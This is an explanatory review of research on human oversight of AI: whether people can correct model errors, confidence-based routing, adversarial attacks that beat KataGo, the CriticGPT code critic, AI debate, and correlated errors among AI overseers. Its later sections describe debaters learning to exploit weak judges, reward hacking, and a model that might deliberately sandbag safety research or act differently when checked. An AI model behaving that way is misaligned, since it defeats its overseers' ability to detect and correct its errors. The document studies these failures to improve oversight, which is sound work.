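Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Most of the datasets were close to work that an overseer might do. People decided whether a household robot should carry out or refuse an instruction, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user would prefer. The researchers chose datasets on which a model had scored below 70% in screening, and rejected several others because models already got nearly everything right. The results therefore apply to tasks that are still difficult for models, and are little evidence of how often people could correct a model in ordinary use.

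Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of the items, and a vote among three unassisted people on 62.5%:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The oracle ceiling is 78.0%, almost 13 points above the AI. A second model would have been a less useful partner. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, versus 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Flash's. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. Physicians and language models showed a similar pattern on written cases.

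Assistance appeared to destroy much of this opportunity. One method showed people Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a reason, and hid how confident Sonnet was in each. The other was a revised version of subtask delegation, using Gemini:

| | Overall | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
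| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better on the items the models got right. But a person who agrees with the AI when it is right adds nothing to a team that already has the AI's answer. If we replace the unassisted votes with those of people who saw Sonnet's answers, the opportunity falls from 12.7% to about 7%, and the oracle ceiling falls from 78% to about 72%. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the three answers and to 84.9% with the subtasks.

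Offering alternatives did not prevent over-reliance. On one deception dataset, when Sonnet's first answer was wrong and another of its answers was right, only 11% of the people who picked a listed answer picked the right one. Sonnet's wording may have revealed the ranking that the display was meant to hide. For example, in one conversation, an assistant answered as if the user were a man, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters chose the correct label, "deceptive". Sonnet gave "not deceptive" a probability of 95%, described the denial as truthful, and introduced the correct reading with "one could argue". Two of the three assisted raters chose the wrong label.

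Subtask delegation was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks on the questions about culture. Most people were therefore reviewing Gemini's answers rather than contributing their own.

The comparison between assisted and unassisted people is observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026 and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small. All the unassisted judgements about household robots came from just 11 people, so one or two careful people could have affected the result. The researchers' software also at first discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers about culture because people had typed them in an unexpected form. Discarding them accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset.

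Still, a difference in ability between the groups would not easily explain the main result. If the assisted people had been less able, they should have done worse on all kinds of items, but they did better on the items the model got right. The experiment with nine displays, which ran its groups side by side, also found that the AI's verdicts and reasoning helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong.

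### Why better calibration did not rescue routing

Shi and colleagues tried several measures of the AI's confidence, with and without rescaling, and three rules for choosing between its answer and the people's. Across 260 combinations of dataset, measure, rescaling and human–AI pair, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of people and AI, even when they picked whichever rule had worked best on the test items. Combining answers did slightly better when all 3,163 test items were pooled. Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, and the best rule for combining it with unassisted people scored 68.0%. Choosing perfectly between their answers would have scored 79.1%.

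Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, so it contained information about which answers were wrong. Rescaling improved its calibration across the combined datasets but left large calibration errors within each one. For example, a score of 80% might mean 95% accuracy on one kind of question and 60% on another. A single correction that matched the average accuracy would still be wrong for both kinds, and a single threshold would send people too many questions of the first kind and too few of the second.

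Routing also requires estimating when people are likely to be right, and their confidence was even less informative. Agreement among the three raters had an AUROC of only 0.64 for distinguishing their right answers from wrong ones.

The worst failures came when the AI was consistently wrong. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times it was asked, so a router that used consistency as a measure of confidence kept Sonnet's answer instead of people's correct ones. Judgements about safety and deception matter most to an overseer, and on the three datasets that covered them, this router and the one that went by content both missed about 59% of the corrections people could have supplied. On the other five datasets, both missed only 3–4%.

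Other signals may be better than a model's self-reported ones. In a separate analysis of answers from Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, Shi and colleagues trained an estimator to predict from the model's reasoning whether its answer was right. The estimator reached an AUROC of 0.73 on two deception datasets, versus 0.62 for consistency across repeated answers. But when they used trained estimators for routing in the main study, none consistently beat the better of people and AI.

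### Why the first study succeeded

The three studies differed in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Checking single sentences | Knowledge, puzzles, long texts, deception | Mostly safety-related judgements |
| AI | Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained for the task | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
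| People alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| Best routing | 89.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |

*People had no assistance. The last two columns cover test items only.*

The gap between people and AI partly explains Xu and colleagues' result, since people who trail by 19 points should decide few of the questions. But the gap can't explain why routing worked better in the first study than in the third, where people were only about two points behind the AI. The model's general strength can't explain it either, because the first study used Gemini 1.5 Pro, the oldest of the three models, although training and a search engine had made it good at one task.

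The task seems to matter more. Jain and colleagues used one kind of question, so a given level of confidence meant roughly the same thing across questions. People could also search the web themselves, so they did not have to rely on what the AI had found. When the AI's 50 attempts disagreed, a person still had a good chance of finding the right answer.

The other two studies offer some support for this explanation, because both included questions whose answers people could look up. In Xu and colleagues' study, routing raised accuracy on one such set from 86.7% to 88.3%, a gain of only three questions. In Shi and colleagues' study, routing between Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy on questions from the same source from 81.2% to 86.2%, by far the largest gain for that pair on any dataset. Routing with Gemini, which already scored 89.2%, produced almost no gain.

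People can also help when they have nothing to look up. They correctly refused 48 unsafe household tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that they accepted. In this case people had the knowledge, but the routers lacked a signal for when to use it.

All three studies used crowd workers as raters, and none recruited specialists. Jain and colleagues selected for general competence, and the other two studies used a pool of people with experience of AI-related tasks. In Xu and colleagues' study, the raters' vote on graduate-level science questions was right only 44% of the time, and scientists would presumably have found more of the AI's errors. A security engineer reviewing an agent's code might catch sabotage that a crowd worker would miss. Specialists might also resemble the practised fact-checkers, who no longer gained from evidence and did worse when they saw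 the AI's conclusions.

Shi and colleagues propose testing two approaches on safety tasks: showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, and asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice. They want these tests to include confident but wrong AI answers. The evidence display has so far been shown to work only on sentences that the AI had marked as doubtful, and a router based on confidence would never send the other sentences to people.

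## Overseeing AI that is stronger than its overseers

Confident errors are even harder to catch when the AI is better on average than anyone available to check it. The AI's confidence gives no warning of the error, and when the overseer disagrees with the AI, the overseer is usually wrong.

Some clinical findings should still apply here, because they concern how people respond to advice rather than medicine itself. Wrong AI verdicts often misled both physicians and fact-checkers. A reviewer can also overturn more right answers than wrong ones, so a developer needs to compare the AI's results with and without review. Findings about which errors people catch are less likely to carry over. A radiologist knows why a patient has a chest drain, but the overseer of a much stronger AI may have little knowledge of that kind. In the board game Go, however, a little such knowledge has been enough for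 people to catch a stronger AI's errors.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. The best programs are far stronger than any professional. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo by two games to one, but Ifeng's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he had a two-stone head start. Even so, few people in the Go world expected him to win.

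Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go AI KataGo. Amateurs could beat this attacker, but it learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo searched 10 million steps before each move, which can take over an hour even on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

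People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from records of the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Watching a strong system in ordinary use may therefore reveal little about its worst errors.

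KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with rings to its training, and the original attacker then lost all 50 games against one new version. After further training, however, the attacker won 47% of games against that version at a superhuman setting. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers:

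| Defence | Attacker's main reported win rate | Win rate when the program searched 65,536 steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions with rings | 92% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 90% | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 78% |

The attackers in the top two rows needed only 8% and 26% as much computing power as the programs they beat. Most of the new attacks still used rings, with changes that a person would find minor and no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, because a program trained mainly on games against itself may get too little experience of such positions.

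*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a later network cut an attacking program's success rate from 70.4% to 23.9%. But Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack is easy, so the harder test is an attacker trained specifically against the new network.

An amateur who knows about rings can't judge most of KataGo's moves but could usefully step in at this one kind of position, much like sending scans with chest drains to a radiologist. This kind of handoff works only after someone has found the weakness, which neither KataGo's confidence nor its record in ordinary games would have revealed. An attacker can also create the rare position in every game, whereas diseases don't deliberately produce images that software misreads.

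### Critics that point out faults

One way to help overseers is to train an AI to criticise another AI's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on faults in computer code. To create training examples, the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. Other programmers then reviewed Python code, with or without CriticGPT's comments. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the language.

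The critic caught many more of the inserted bugs than the programmers did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Programmers who started from its comments wrote reviews about as thorough as the critic's own, with fewer invented bugs. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out false alarms. The cardiologists who worked with AMIE seem to have helped similarly, by leaving out care the patient didn't need.

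Whether this is complementarity depends on the measure. Jain and colleagues count the study as a failure to beat the AI, because the teams were no more thorough than the critic. But McAleese and colleagues could also adjust how readily the critic reported problems. When it reported more, it missed fewer bugs but invented more. At a given rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints, the teams were more thorough than the critic at any setting. A developer who cares about both missed and invented bugs would therefore benefit from including the programmers.

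The critic also found faults that a single human rater had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the criticism agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. Without the critic, a second person rated "flawless" answers as seriously flawed only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its comments may have wrongly persuaded some people.

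### Debate

A critic can mislead an overseer too, so some researchers have two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so a judge who couldn't find an error alone may recognise it once a debater points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

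In early experiments, debate helped judges mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Recent experiments have tested debate on subjects where people start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a wrong belief. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser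 instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is still low for a choice between two statements. The percentages imply about 92 judges, few enough that people who were only guessing could fairly easily have scored as well. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3%. But GPT-5.2 was right on about 85% of the claims before it was shown any debate. People would have done much better by adopting its answers, so debate achieved augmentation but not complementarity.

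Results for AI judges are less consistent. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In that study, weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic agreed or disagreed. The researchers compared this setup with one that had no critic.

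The critic helped in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking when it had a critic, treating the critic's comments as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern resembles the results for explanations in medicine, where an argument helped most when the reader could test it.

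Most of the gain came from the critic's opening comment, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. For tasks like these, a developer might therefore get most of the benefit of debate from one independent critique, without running a full debate. The gain came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which is what an overseer needs, while they rejected about as many right answers as before.

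Simple forms of help don't always work, even when they present both sides. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), evaluators knew that a model was usually, but not always, right. Showing them arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but neither of the paper's two studies found an overall advantage. In one study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. An overseer who sees the AI's answer before looking for evidence may find mostly evidence that supports it.

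### Why AI overseers are not a full answer

If people are the weaker judges, a developer could replace them with AI systems, which are cheaper and sometimes more accurate. In the COVID-19 experiments, AI judges given the profiles of human participants reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people. But an overseer's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the outputs that the AI it oversees gets wrong.

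Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A second AI that is equally accurate checks its answers, and so does a person who would get 150 of the questions wrong. Assume that errors correlate as strongly as Shi and colleagues measured on their safety tasks, at 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between people and a model:

| Overseer | Own errors | AI's errors missed | Right answers wrongly challenged |
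|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| Person | 150 | 59 | 91 |

The person makes 50% more errors than the second AI but misses slightly fewer of the first AI's errors. The person also makes more than twice as many false challenges. These extra challenges may be acceptable where a challenge only triggers a closer look and a missed error could be disastrous, but not where each one delays urgent work.

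The advantage of using a second AI to oversee the first could shrink as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. Larger and more accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. Using an overseer from another developer may therefore help less than hoped.

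A model used as a judge may also favour its own answers. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that identified this tendency, known as self-enhancement bias. If a developer used such a model to rate answers for training, the model could reward its own style and flaws over better answers.

People have biases too, like the evaluators who grew more confident in wrong answers. But people's biases partly differ from the AI's, which is a reason to combine human and AI overseers, provided that each judges independently before seeing the other's answer.

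### How overseeing AI differs from medicine

In medicine, a biopsy or a few years of follow-up often shows who was right, but if an overseer approves a research plan with a subtle flaw, nobody may ever find out. Without such a reference standard, a developer can't measure the opportunity or the risk, train a routing rule on past cases, or tell overseers which of their judgements were wrong. Planting known errors is a partial substitute. But McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural bugs people had already caught, so results on planted errors may not predict results on real ones.

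The gap in ability is also likely to widen. *Confirmation bias* re-examines earlier data that had made simple forms of AI help look promising. The people in those experiments knew things the models didn't, which probably contributed to the good results. People have less of this advantage over newer models. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

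A program that reads mammograms usually learns to match diagnoses, whereas developers often train language models to produce answers that raters approve of. Training for approval tends to remove the errors that raters notice and leave the ones they miss, so the model's errors can overlap more with the raters' own over time. Measurements of how often people correct a model could therefore become too high after the model has trained on their ratings.

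Debate has the same weakness if debaters learn to win over the judge by means other than being right. Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026 that trained models through debate. In one, training with a weaker AI judge made the debaters more accurate at mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI ratings. Reward hacking is when a model earns high ratings without doing what its developer wanted.

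An AI's errors may also be strategic, unlike those of a mammography program. For example, a language model might deliberately do poor work on safety research without disclosing it. If an AI's errors depend on a task's purpose, or on whether anyone seems to be checking, its record on one set of tasks can be a poor guide to its record on others. A random sample of outputs gives a fair estimate of the error rate only if the AI can't tell which outputs are in the sample and the overseer can recognise the errors.

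### When checking is easier than producing

An overseer may not need to be as capable as the AI, because checking work is often easier than doing it. McAleese and colleagues note that training on human ratings relies on this difference, since people can usually judge an answer faster than they can write an ideal one. If checking remains easier than doing as AI improves, weaker overseers could remain useful for a long time.

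CriticGPT, for example, found a bug in a function that ChatGPT had written to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". A programmer could easily overlook this bug, but can confirm it in a minute once CriticGPT has pointed it out.

In an experiment by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to logic puzzles. Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while Pro solved 62.5%. A critic still raised Flash's score as a judge by 14 points, by helping it recognise errors in answers to puzzles it could rarely solve.

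Checking a reported fault is much easier than establishing that no faults remain. A single failed test can confirm a bug, but a program can pass a thousand tests and still have others. Even on short pieces of code, programmers in a study by McAleese and colleagues took a median of about 50 minutes to write a review and missed many bugs that an AI critic found. Better AI critics can catch more of the bugs that reviewers miss, but a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues found that larger models also produce work that is harder to criticise.

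The argument is therefore strongest where a fault leaves something the overseer can test, such as a program that gives the wrong output or a quotation that doesn't match its source. It is weaker for judgements such as whether an experiment is well designed, and Elasky and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to that kind of work.

An overseer who can wait for the result and undo any damage needs much less skill than one who must approve each move in advance. Anyone who knows the rules can work out who won a finished game of Go, but by then it is too late to save a captured ring of stones.
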